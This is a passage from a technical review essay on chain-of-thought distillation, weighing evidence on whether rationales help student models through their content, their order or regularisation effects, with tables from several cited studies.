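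Training then improved on the prompted score in 73.3% of cases, by about 0.8 points on average. That may overstate the gain, because Sin and colleagues also report averages over three training runs for three of the models and three of the benchmarks, and these are only about 0.1 points above the scores from prompting alone. They repeated the runs to compare loss on the justification alone with loss on both the justification and the answer. Leaving the answer out of the loss gave better scores in all nine cases, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. But training on both left the models below their prompted scores every time, so the comparison mainly shows that training directly on the answers did harm. The study had no label-only training run, so it doesn't measure the gain that researchers set out to explain in the distillation studies.

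The source of the justifications also mattered. Sin and colleagues trained Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on its own justifications, on those of a stronger expert model, and on expert justifications that Mistral-Small had rephrased. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 45.2% with its own justifications, 38.4% with the rephrased ones and 36.4% with the expert's. On the other three tests, the differences were about a point or less. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text in its own style.

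Only the expert version is distillation from a teacher. Trained on expert justifications, Mistral-Small scored lower than it had with prompting alone on three broad reasoning tests, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. This is only one model, so the result hardly refutes the placement studies, but it means the positive results in *Post-Reasoning* come from models learning from themselves.

Sin and colleagues also tested whether any request for more text would have the same effect. They asked three untrained models to answer and then add a summary, a statement of confidence or a justification.

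| Benchmark | Answer only | Then a summary | Then confidence | Then a justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 33.7 | 32.6 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.6 | 43.5 | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| GSM8K | 20.8 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.8 |

(Average accuracy in per cent. The answer-only column averages the same three models' scores from the main experiment.)

Asking for a justification helped most each time, so the gain does not come just from being asked to write more. But asking for a confidence statement produced most of the gain on MMLU-Pro, and that request also asked for "a brief explanation", so it was partly a request for a justification. These controls tested only prompting, and no one trained a model on summaries or confidence statements to see whether justifications also help most in training.

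### Multi-step mathematics

Answer-first training wins mostly on questions that need only one fact or one comparison. Mathematics problems with several dependent steps are a better test of whether a student needs to reason first.

In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, reasoning first scored slightly higher on GSM8K. GPT2-Large scored 6.97% when it reasoned first, 6.59% when it answered first and 6.14% when trained with labels only. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so GPT2-Large solved five more problems by reasoning first than by answering first. For T5-Large the difference was two problems. On SVAMP, one student did better reasoning first and the other did better answering first. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning first has an irreplaceable advantage on complex questions. That may be right, but these results can't show it, because the students failed more than 90% of the GSM8K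 problems.

They also built a student that decides for each question whether to reason or answer first. It learned to reason first about whether a hundred thousand lolcats would fit on a first-generation iPhone, and to answer first when asked whether sandals are safe in snow. This student matched or beat both fixed orders on all twelve tasks. But it also had an extra trained component to judge the questions, so its results may not be due only to the choice of order.

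Magister and colleagues' much larger T5 student did improve substantially on GSM8K when trained to reason before answering, but they did not train an answer-first student for comparison.

*Post-Reasoning* contains the clearest sign that the order of reasoning and answer matters a great deal on such problems, although this evidence comes from prompting rather than distillation. Some of the models Sin and colleagues tested can also write a long trace before they answer, and the table shows one of them, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. AMC 8 and AMC 12 are American school mathematics competitions, and HMMT is the Harvard-MIT tournament.

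| Test | Answer only | Answer, then justify | Trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.7 | 47.7 | 97.4 |
| AMC 8 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 92.2 |
| AMC 12 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 82.3 |
| HMMT, February | 8.4 | 8.4 | 35.3 |

(Accuracy in per cent.)

Asking the model to justify its answer afterwards added at most three points, while having it write a trace first added 27 to 64. Training on justifications did not close the gap, and the trained model reached only 22.5% on AMC 12 without a trace. Qwen3.5 had already learned to write traces before this experiment, so the table doesn't show what a student would gain from distillation in each format. It does show that a model able to solve a problem can still fail when it has to answer immediately. A distilled student that answers first would face the same limit.

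### When answering first also fails

The answer-first format can also do worse than no reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Aux-Think*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to navigate simulated buildings by following written instructions. At each step, the model receives camera images and chooses a move, such as turning left by 30 degrees. A 72-billion-parameter teacher wrote a rationale for every move in the training data.

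| Training format | Routes completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 35.1 |
| Reasoning-first | 11.4 |
| Answer-first | 29.0 |
| Separate tasks | 41.3 |

The reasoning-first model almost never succeeded on routes of more than 70 steps. This fits the argument that a single mistake in a rationale can send the model the wrong way. Its next rationale then has to describe a place that never came up in training, because all the training routes were correct.

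The answer-first result is harder to explain. The model chooses each move before it writes the rationale, and at the next step it receives only the instruction and the images, so its rationales can't affect its later moves. The harm must happen in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that having to produce an explanation disturbs the internal states the model uses to choose its move. If so, this is the same attention effect, but here it makes the answer worse. Alternatively, the long rationales may have made up most of the loss and left the model with too little training in choosing moves. But Wang and colleagues found that changing the rationale's weight helped only modestly, so this is unlikely to explain all of the harm.

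The separate-task model scored highest, so the rationales contained something useful, and the model could use it without writing out any reasoning. Teaching the move and its explanation as one text failed.

Sin and colleagues mention a second vision study, *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), led by Ming Li, with a similar result for answer-first training. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, so its method is further from distillation.

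*Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that learned from 900 examples to answer multiple-choice questions about film clips. Rationales of one or two sentences gave strong gains when they came after the answer and made the model worse when they came before it. The text-only questions, which also ask for one choice at a time, showed the same pattern, so vision tasks themselves don't seem to be the problem.

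## Which words in the rationale carry the benefit?

On short multiple-choice questions, a few content words account for nearly all of the benefit. An answer-first student gains almost as much from a rationale with its words shuffled as from the original, and just as much from about 15 well-chosen tokens. The words have to connect the question to the answer, because words that only resemble the answer don't help. It is less clear how much the student gains when the rationale repeats the answer, since nobody has run the obvious control.

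### Shuffling the words

Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words of each rationale and retrained their three students with the shuffled text either before or after the answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the change from the intact rationale in brackets.

| Dataset | Guessing | Student | Shuffled, reasoning-first | Shuffled, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | GPT-2 | 34.6 (−32.6) | 69.6 (−1.4) |
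| CommonsenseQA | 20 | Phi-1.5 | 19.4 (−51.5) | 72.2 (−0.4) |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | Gemma-2B | 25.8 (−44.8) | 71.1 (−1.5) |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | GPT-2 | 41.6 (−28.1) | 70.2 (−0.1) |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | Phi-1.5 | 38.8 (−24.7) | 69.5 (−3.0) |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | Gemma-2B | 35.2 (−30.7) | 67.3 (−1.7) |
| QuaRel | 50 | GPT-2 | 32.9 (−33.4) | 70.6 (−0.5) |
| QuaRel | 50 | Phi-1.5 | 45.3 (−34.7) | 81.0 (−0.4) |
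| QuaRel | 50 | Gemma-2B | 20.5 (−54.4) | 76.5 (−1.7) |

The answer-first students lost 1.2 points on average, so they kept about 7.1 of the 8.3 points they had gained over label-only training. Wadhwa and colleagues call this nearly no effect. But the loss appears in all nine rows, so word order may contribute a little.

The shuffling may also have removed less order than it seems. In the one printed example, the shuffled baseball rationale is the original with its words in reverse order, apart from the first three. Neighbouring words therefore stay together, as in "nerds than strength more". A random shuffle would almost never produce this, so the example may have been written by hand.

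### Why the reasoning-first students collapsed

The reasoning-first students lost between 25 and 54 points. Some of their scores are too low to be explained by the loss of coherent reasoning they had relied on.

Gemma-2B scored 20.5% on QuaRel, where guessing would get about half the questions right. If its readable answers were right at least half the time, it gave readable answers to at most 41% of the questions. Most of its failures were therefore probably failures to produce an answer. Wadhwa and colleagues don't report how often this happened with shuffled text. But when they replaced many of the words with mask symbols in a related test, they saw students write them until they reached the output limit. Shuffled text has no sentence structure to mark where it ends, so a student that learns to write it may have similar trouble stopping.

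Shuffling also removes a shortcut. The intact rationale opens with the answer, which a reasoning-first student can copy at the end. Students do pick up this kind of habit. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, training on reasoning written with the answer in view made a student state its own answers early more often. The increase was 9.4 points even on the 387 problems that all the tested students solved. Shuffling can put the answer letter anywhere in the rationale, and that alone could lower the accuracy of a student that had never used its reasoning.

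### Hiding words at random

In the masking test, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of each rationale's tokens with a mask symbol. Answer-first students beat students trained only on labels until more than about 60% of the tokens were masked, and after that they matched them. Reasoning-first students declined quickly once about 40% of the tokens were masked, and at 60% they did worse than students trained without rationales.

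With half its words masked, the baseball rationale still contains "bodybuilders", "more" and "nerds", but not "strength". The student can still gain from masked rationales because different words are masked in each one. QuaRel has 1,948 training questions, so a student that misses "strength" in one rationale will probably see it in another.

Hiding 60% of an average rationale leaves about 15 tokens. Even 15 tokens chosen at random, then, seem to preserve some of the gain.

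### How integrated gradients ranks the words

To test whether 15 tokens could preserve the full benefit, Wadhwa and colleagues chose the tokens using integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method, which divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. The method starts from a neutral input, which for text can be all zeros, and moves in small equal steps along a straight line to the real input. At every step it measures the gradient, meaning how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. It then averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the distance that the number travelled. For input number $x_i$, neutral value $x'_i$ and model output $F$, the score is

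$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows why the gradient at the real input is not enough. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, as if $x$ did not matter. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the output for the real input and that for the neutral one.

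Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to a GPT-2 student trained in the reasoning-first format and scored how much each rationale token contributed to the student's final answer. They kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens. For the baseball question, this left "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster".

Another method might have chosen quite different tokens. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared the 10% of tokens that each of several methods ranked highest in a sentiment task. Integrated gradients shared between 16% and 49% of its selection with each of the other methods, compared with 10% expected by chance. The 15 tokens may therefore be sufficient, but other sets could be too.

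### Fifteen tokens are enough if they are the right ones

Wadhwa and colleagues placed the selected tokens after the answer and retrained all three students. They also tried words chosen by people and words similar to the answer. The table shows accuracy on QuaRel, the only dataset with all of these tests.

| Text after the answer | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (label-only) | 59.1 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
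| Full rationale | 71.0 | 81.4 | 78.2 |
| Top 15 tokens | 71.3 | 82.7 | 79.0 |
| Top 15 tokens, shuffled | 71.5 | 81.8 | 78.9 |
| Words people chose | 67.1 | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | 59.9 | 75.5 | 72.1 |

Across the three datasets, students trained on only the top 15 tokens scored an average of 1.0 points higher than students trained on the full rationale, and 0.6 points higher when those tokens were shuffled. These differences are small enough that they could be noise, but removing more than half of the rationale did not lower the students' average scores.

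Annotators marked up to 15 words that they thought were necessary to answer the question, and these words gave about half the gain of the full rationale. The annotators marked 59% of the top-scoring tokens, and those made up 73% of the words they marked. They therefore marked about a fifth fewer words than the automatic method, so their selection may have done worse partly because it was shorter. Wadhwa and colleagues caution that different instructions might have produced a different selection.

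Pruthi and colleagues found a similar result with film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that supported each rating. Training a student to predict the highlights as an extra task changed its accuracy from 75.5% to 75.2% with 600 training reviews, and from 81.1% to 82.5% with 1,200. Training the student's attention to focus on the same passages instead raised accuracy to 81.5% with 600 reviews and 84.0% with 1,200. The highlights contained useful information, but the student learned less of it by predicting them than by being trained to attend to them.

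For the last row of the table, Wadhwa and colleagues used Word2Vec, a tool that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They took the 15 words closest to the answer, which for "bodybuilder" might include "weightlifter". Averaged over all three datasets, the effect was almost exactly zero. This is a useful control because it has about as much extra text as the top-token test, in the same position and on a related subject. But it lacks words that link the answer to the question, such as "strength", which connects a bodybuilder to the speed of a pitch.

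This is good evidence that label-relevant cues carry the benefit. The right words are enough, their order hardly matters, and words related only to the answer don't help. But a student that repeatedly sees "bodybuilders" with "strength" might learn a fact about bodybuilders, or it might only learn to favour that option when certain words appear in the question. Either would raise accuracy on similar questions, so the tests can't show which happened.

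### How much is repetition of the answer?

The rationales also repeat the answer, which could be a less interesting reason for the gain. A rationale can open with the answer's letter and then give no real support for it, as in one of the worked examples that Wadhwa and colleagues put in the teacher's prompts. The question is about food in a cow's stomach, but the printed options belong to a different question, and the correct one is a suitcase. The rationale gives the answer as B because digestive enzymes break food down, and never mentions the suitcase.

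Teachers often justify whatever answer they receive. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the teacher's input with a wrong one. The teacher reproduced the wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance.

Human explanations leak answers too. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted 1,221 human explanations for CommonsenseQA questions by hand. About 52% gave away the answer, and most of those added no background knowledge. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that leakage could inflate scores on measures of explanation quality. On a set of true-or-false questions, one earlier measure scored human-written explanations at 0.138 and bare statements of the answer ("The answer is True" or "The answer is False") at 0.406.

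Jiang and colleagues used integrated gradients to find words that leak an answer. Wadhwa and colleagues used the same method to find important words, and the first token it selected from the baseball rationale was "B". So some of the highest-scoring tokens may just be copies of the answer.

Even so, repeating the letter probably explains little of the answer-first gain. When an answer-first student reaches "The answer is B" in the rationale, it has already seen the correct "B" a few tokens earlier, so it can predict the second one by copying. Once it has learned to copy, the repeated letter adds almost nothing to the loss. The repetition would matter more in the separate-task format, where the student would have to predict the letter in the rationale from the question alone.

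Repeating the answer in words might help more. The label is only a letter, and "bodybuilders" in the rationale shows the student which option B refers to. A small model may need practice matching letters to options. The Word2Vec result is some evidence against this, because words close in meaning to the correct option should have given similar practice. However, those lists did not include the option itself.

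Two more training runs, neither of which Wadhwa and colleagues did, would largely settle which words carry the benefit. In one, the text after the answer would be only "The answer is B, a bodybuilder". In the other, the rationale would keep its argument but lose the opening clause that repeats the answer. The teacher prompt in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) would suit the second run. It gives the teacher the correct label but forbids yes, no, true, false or any synonym in the explanation. This removes the repetition, but an explanation written to justify a known label can still reveal it in other words.

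### Cue words without valid reasoning

An explanation can also help a model when the explanation's argument is wrong. In *FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023), GPT-3 wrote an explanation for every possible label of a sentence pair, including the wrong ones, and a classifier with 355 million parameters used these explanations to choose a label. The classifier reached 84.3% on e-SNLI, compared with 78.6% for the best method without explanations.

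Zhou and colleagues then rated a small sample of the explanations that GPT-3 had written for the correct label. Only 45% logically supported the label, but 95% had the wording that usually goes with it. For example, "not know" often appears in explanations of why one sentence neither follows from another nor contradicts it.

To test whether the classifier relied on this wording, the researchers replaced nouns and verbs at random. For example, "The man is smiling, not frowning" might become "The sailor is creating, not working". When the classifier had only the altered explanation, it changed its prediction 4.5% of the time on e-SNLI and never changed it on e-HANS, a similar dataset built from sentence templates.

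These cues differ from those in the baseball rationale. The e-SNLI labels mean the same thing in every example, so a phrase like "not know" can signal one of them throughout the dataset. No stock phrase could signal the answer B in QuaRel, because B refers to something new in each question. Zhou and colleagues also scrambled nouns and verbs without much effect, and those kinds of words make up most of the top tokens from the baseball rationale. *FLamE* is therefore strong evidence that explanations can help without valid reasoning, but only weak evidence that content words like "strength" are what help a distilled student. Its classifier also received explanations at test time, which an answer-first student does not.

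### Reading a trace is not the same as learning from one

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) seems to extend the shuffling result to long traces on much harder problems. Chen, Liao and colleagues had three large models write traces, altered the traces, and then had each model answer immediately with its own altered trace in view. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME.

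| Trace given to the model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Intact | 91.3 |
| Lines shuffled | 90.9 |
| Words shuffled | 62.2 |
| All letters masked | 96.0 |
| Correct answer masked | 73.3 |
| All letters and the correct answer removed | 58.7 |
| All digits masked | 0.0 |

The other two models lost almost nothing when the words were shuffled. Evidently a model can find an answer in a badly disordered trace. The trace usually states the answer, often several times, and masking it lowered the score by 18 points. Even with the answer masked, the last step may be easy to redo. In one printed trace the answer is 70, and masking every 70 would still leave the sum "21+49".

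None of these models trained on the altered traces, and Chen, Liao and colleagues limit their claim to extracting answers. The model had already solved the problem in the normal order before its trace was shuffled. An answer-first student has no trace for the test question, so it has to learn something from the rationales for other questions that it can apply to a new one.

Sun and colleagues trained a T5 model to answer CommonsenseQA questions with a human explanation in the input. It scored 97.8% with explanations at test time but only 31.4% without them, well below the 57.0% of a model trained without explanations. It had learned to take the answer from the explanation and had become worse at answering the question itself. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on e-SNLI, where a classifier trained with explanations and tested without them scored 60.5%, compared with 78.3% for one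 trained without them.

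## Does meaningless text help as well?

Meaningless text helps a little on some tasks and not at all on others. The strongest evidence that it helps comes from Shah and colleagues, whose student models got better at rating conversations even when random words replaced the explanations in their training data. But random dictionary words gave only about a tenth of the usual gain on conversations like those in training. Random words from real explanations gave more, but those words carry information about the task. In a more direct test, student models trained on rationales from other examples mostly did slightly worse than those trained only on labels.

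### Random words in place of explanations

Shah and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to rate how natural, comprehensive and on-topic replies in conversations were. They used low-rank adapters, which freeze the model's own parameters and train a small set of added ones. They made 18 comparisons, covering three kinds of rating on each of six datasets. Each dataset had 10,000 training conversations. They measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the student's score and the reference score.

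After one pass through the data, explanations lowered the error in 17 of the 18 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. The average error fell from 0.0188 to 0.0146. With more training, the students trained only on labels often began to overfit. Those trained with explanations were more resistant, as we would expect if explanations act as a regulariser.

To test whether the explanations had to be meaningful, Shah and colleagues mixed the six datasets and replaced each explanation with random words. The table gives the error on naturalness after one pass, multiplied by 1,000. It separates the six datasets from Golden, a test set that supplied no training conversations. The percentages show how much of the gain from real explanations each version achieved.

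| Text attached to the score | Error, six datasets | Share of gain | Error, Golden | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (label-only) | 18.0 | – | 17.5 | – |
| Dictionary words | 17.4 | 10% | 12.8 | 81% |
| Words from all explanations | 16.1 | 35% | 11.8 | 98% |
| The same, common words more often | 16.3 | 31% | 14.1 | 59% |
| Words from explanations with the same score | 15.4 | 47% | 12.5 | 86% |
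| The same, common words more often | 16.3 | 31% | 13.4 | 71% |
| Real explanations | 12.5 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% |

Every version except the one with dictionary words beat label-only training on all seven test sets. The dictionary-word version did better than label-only training on four, the same on one and slightly worse on two.

In their abstract, Shah and colleagues emphasise that incoherent text often closes much of the gap to real explanations, and they attribute the gains less to meaning than to structure. But in their analysis, they call the benefit of completely random words limited and stress the content of the explanations. The six datasets support the analysis, while Golden supports the abstract.

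The results on Golden are the best evidence for the regularisation view, because dictionary words can't teach a student anything about naturalness, yet they gave four-fifths of the gain. But scores on Golden depend heavily on the training conversations. Label-only students trained on one of the six datasets had errors between 14.7 and 25.4. The best of them, with no added text, closed about half the gap between the mixed label-only student and the one trained with real explanations. The mixed label-only student may have done unusually badly on this test set, which would make any added text look good.

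### What the random words still tell the student

Words drawn from the explanations include the task's vocabulary, so training on them could help a student use what it has learned about natural conversation when it gives a score. On the six datasets, replacing dictionary words with these words added 25 percentage points to the share of the gain. Drawing them only from explanations with the same score added just 12 more. So the words' subject matter seems to have mattered more than their link to particular scores.

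None of these versions changed only the order of an explanation's words, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with rationales, so the comparison doesn't show how much a student would gain from the right words in the wrong order.

Differences between the tasks probably explain why these results differ from those of Wadhwa and colleagues, who found that 15 words similar to the answer gave no gain on multiple-choice questions. The question is the same for every conversation in the rating task, so vocabulary from one explanation is relevant to all the others. In QuaRel, however, words about bodybuilders are of little use for a question about friction.

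Random text has also had mixed effects when it replaces explanations in a model's input. *ExpBERT* (2020) reports a model that scored 52.9 on the Spouse dataset without explanations, 56.4 with random words in their place and 63.5 with the real ones. On a second dataset, Disease, the corresponding scores were 49.7, 49.6 and 52.4, so random words made almost no difference. In *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023), random context that could be tuned during training beat written explanations by 1.15% on average, but the tuning may have made that context informative.

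*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tested explanations in prompt examples, without any training, and found that explanations from another domain consistently lowered performance. Swapping explanations within the same domain had mixed effects, possibly because the swapped text still contained cues relevant to the task.

Shah and colleagues also cut real explanations to different lengths. The first 25 to 50 words worked about as well as the full text. This doesn't rule out regularisation, whose benefit could also level off as explanations get longer. But the explanations tended to open with an overall verdict on the reply, so the first 25 words often held the most useful information.

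### A label with one-fortieth of the loss

Added text also reduces the label's share of an averaged loss, whatever the text says. Suppose the score is one token and the added text is 39 tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{40}\left(\ell_{\text{label}} + \sum_{j=1}^{39}\ell_j\right)$$

With plain gradient descent, each example now pushes the student towards its label one-fortieth as hard as in label-only training, which is like dividing the learning rate for labels by 40. At that rate, a label-only student that starts to overfit after one pass might take many more passes to start overfitting.

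Most fine-tuning uses an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. Multiplying a label-only loss by one-fortieth therefore changes almost nothing. Added tokens still dilute the label, because their gradients increase the size that Adam divides by. If all 40 tokens have equally large gradients in unrelated directions, the combined gradient is about $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ times as large as one of them. After Adam rescales it, the label's contribution is about one-sixth of what it would be alone. That is much milder than a reduction to one-fortieth, but it could still delay overfitting.

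The dictionary words are a rough test of this idea. If there were about as many of them as the words they replaced, they diluted the label about as much as a real explanation did. They may have diluted it more, since a student can never learn to predict them and they keep disturbing its parameters. Yet they produced only a tenth of the gain on the six datasets. Unless the dictionary words also did harm that hid a larger benefit, dilution explains little of the improvement there. It could explain much more of it on Golden.

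The timing also counts against overfitting as the main explanation. The errors in the table come from the end of the first pass, when the student has trained on each conversation only once and so has had no chance to memorise labels through repetition. The added text may well prevent overfitting later, but students with real explanations were already ahead after the first pass.

In a proper control, researchers would average the label loss and the text loss separately, and give the label the same weight whether the student trains on real explanations, random words or no text. They would also try lower learning rates for the label-only student, because rescaling its loss has little effect under Adam. If real explanations kept their advantage, dilution could not be the cause. Hsieh and colleagues averaged the two losses separately in their separate-task format, and their students still gained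 from rationales. So rationales can help without dilution, though dilution may add to the gain.

### Do explanations make the student deliberate?

Shah and colleagues also measured entropy inside their student models to look for a reason why added text might help. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it strongly favours one. It is about 1.61 when a model divides its probability equally among five possible scores, and zero when the model is certain. The researchers measured it after each of Mistral's 32 blocks of layers, using intermediate predictions like those Wadhwa and colleagues took from GPT-2.

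Students trained with and without explanations had similar entropy in the early blocks. From block 26 to block 31, those trained with explanations had higher entropy, and the difference was largest at block 31 in all 18 comparisons. At the final block they had lower entropy in 16 of the 18, but this difference was at most 15% of the one at block 31. Shah and colleagues interpret the pattern as the student considering several possibilities before settling on a confident answer.

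Entropy in the intermediate blocks could be higher simply because a student trained to write explanations has to keep more words available than one trained only to write scores. The comparison also used real explanations, so it can't show that random words have the same effect. Wadhwa and colleagues found nearly the opposite in GPT-2, where students trained on rationales favoured the correct answer at earlier layers than students trained only on labels. Both results may be right, since the students, tasks and measurements differed, but together they give little support to the general claim that explanations make models deliberate.

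### Distillation as label smoothing

The idea that a teacher might help without teaching anything is older than chain-of-thought distillation. In the classic form of distillation, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for all the possible answers, mixed with the correct label. The target for answer $k$ is

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\,u_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, $u_k$ is the teacher's probability and $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts. Label smoothing, a common regulariser, uses the same formula without a teacher. It sets every $u_k$ to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of answers. Label smoothing is therefore distillation from a teacher that considers every answer equally likely.

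Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, used this connection to question the usual explanation of why distillation works, which is that the teacher's probabilities show which wrong answers resemble the right one. They found that a poorly trained teacher, much less accurate than its student, could still improve the student, and concluded that some of the benefit comes from softening the targets.

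Training on softer targets discourages a student from becoming too confident. For a five-choice question with $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.92 for the correct answer and 0.02 for each of the others. A student that matches these targets has a loss of about 0.39, while one that assigns 0.996 to the correct answer and 0.001 to each of the others has a loss of about 0.56.

Only part of this carries over to reasoning text. In chain-of-thought distillation, the student is usually trained on the words the teacher wrote, without the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives. Sampling many rationales per question, as Li and colleagues did, partly makes up for this by varying the wording, which softens the targets for the reasoning. But the filter keeps only samples with the correct answer, so the target probability for that answer is still 1, and the student can always lower its loss by becoming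 more confident in it.

Random words after a label also leave the label's target probability at 1. They may slow the student's approach to certainty, but unlike label smoothing, they don't penalise certainty. Yuan and colleagues' poor teacher therefore shows that an uninformative teacher can help in principle, but not that random text works the same way. One easy test would be to add label smoothing to label-only training. If that matched the gain from random words, the case that the words act as a regulariser would be much stronger.

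### Real rationales on the wrong examples

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the regularisation view by giving each training example another example's rationale. The text is still fluent and uses the task's vocabulary, but it no longer explains the example it is paired with. If rationales help only through regularisation, these mismatched ones should still help. The same reasoning applies to Caruana's similar test with extra targets.

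The student was BART-Large, trained on 1,000 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The rationale came after the label, so the student answered before writing any misplaced text. Each example also appeared once without its rationale, which kept the text from outweighing the label in training. The table shows label-only accuracy and how each kind of rationale changed it, averaged over five runs.

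| Test | Label-only (%) | Own rationale | Another example's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Questions that people edited to change the label | 71.2 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Questions where common cues point to the wrong label | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| HANS, built to expose reliance on surface patterns | 50.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Swapping the rationales turned a gain into a loss on the first three tests. HANS was the exception, but the student scored close to chance there, and the difference between the two kinds of rationale was small compared with the variation between runs. Ross and colleagues saw a similar trend in three other models.

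A rationale attached to the wrong example may also do harm, for instance if the label "contradiction" is followed by an argument that the first sentence implies the second. That harm could hide a small regularising benefit. Even so, the added text had no net benefit on most of the tests when it didn't explain the example it was attached to.

A second experiment compared two kinds of correct explanation for CommonsenseQA. Explanations of why the right answer was right raised BART-Large's accuracy by 2.2 points from a baseline of 48.3%. Explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. The second kind were about twice as long, but accuracy still fell, by 5.3 points, when they were cut to the same maximum length. If the benefit came from having any sensible text to predict, both kinds of explanation should have helped.

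On the sentence task, rationales tended to make students less dependent on misleading cues when training data was scarce, and often made them more dependent when it was plentiful. This pattern fits regularisation better, since ordinary regularisers also matter most when data is scarce. But extra information also matters most then, because a student with many labelled examples has less left to learn from a rationale.

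### Explanations as protection against shortcuts

*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger effects with a shortcut deliberately added to the training data. In one version, the first noun was plural in every training example with one label and in none with the other. A student could then get every training answer right by looking at that noun. The test data did not have this pattern, so the shortcut would fail there.

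They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 1,000 such examples, with or without human explanations before the answers. On e-SNLI, they used four shortcuts in turn, based on sentence length, verb tense, plural nouns and an automatic grouping of similar sentences. Without explanations, accuracy fell from 91.6% with ordinary training data to an average of 71.4% with a shortcut. With explanations, it fell from 89.2% to 84.4%, so explanations reduced the average drop by 15.4 points. On the other three datasets, they reduced it by 1.2, 6.5 and 9.1 points.

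This resembles regularisation in two respects. The method works without anyone identifying the shortcut, and it usually lowers accuracy slightly when there is no shortcut. On three of the four datasets, explanations lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.0 points with ordinary training data. Regularisation involves the same trade-off when it keeps a student from fitting its training data too closely.

But the student also learns from the explanations what to look for. For a photograph caption about children smiling and waving, the explanation is that children must be present for anyone to see them smile. That directs the student to the meaning of the sentence and away from its length or its first noun. The student also writes an explanation before answering at test time, which could steer it away from the shortcut on each new question. Ludan and colleagues describe the explanations as a signal about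 which features are relevant, so their main result is not evidence for regularisation in the strict sense. Ross and colleagues' test makes it more likely that the explanations help through their content, since misplaced rationales mostly made students worse on questions where common cues mislead.

Telling a model more explicitly which words matter does not reliably help either. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small models with a penalty for directing attention away from words that human annotators had marked. The penalty raised average scores on only 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model. The largest gain was 14%, for BERT on recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics. Although they call the method attention regularisation, it too gives the model information about the task, because the penalty depends on the marked words.

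### Do long rationales make students generalise worse?

In *Skip-Thinking*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also start from the averaged loss but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that the other tokens in a long rationale outweigh the few that carry the reasoning, such as "17 + 10 = 27" in a word problem. In a sample of 50 addition and subtraction problems, these reasoning tokens made up 8.9% of the rationale. The rest was mostly routine wording that varied little between rationales.

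According to Chen and colleagues, averaging over so many similar tokens makes the gradient too smooth and leads the student to a sharp minimum, where the loss is low but rises steeply if the parameters change slightly. Researchers often associate large training batches with sharp minima, and sharp minima with poor generalisation. A long rationale acts like a large batch because each update averages over more tokens. On this view, extra text makes the student learn the teacher's style quickly but its reasoning badly.

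Their remedy is to divide each rationale into chunks and train the student on one chunk at a time. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, this raised GPT-2's accuracy from 56.9% to 100%. On the other six tasks, the average gain was only 1.7 points. Accuracy also rose as they reduced the batch size, which they take as strong support for the argument about minima. But smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, and chunking turns one training example into several. Either could raise accuracy without making the minimum flatter.

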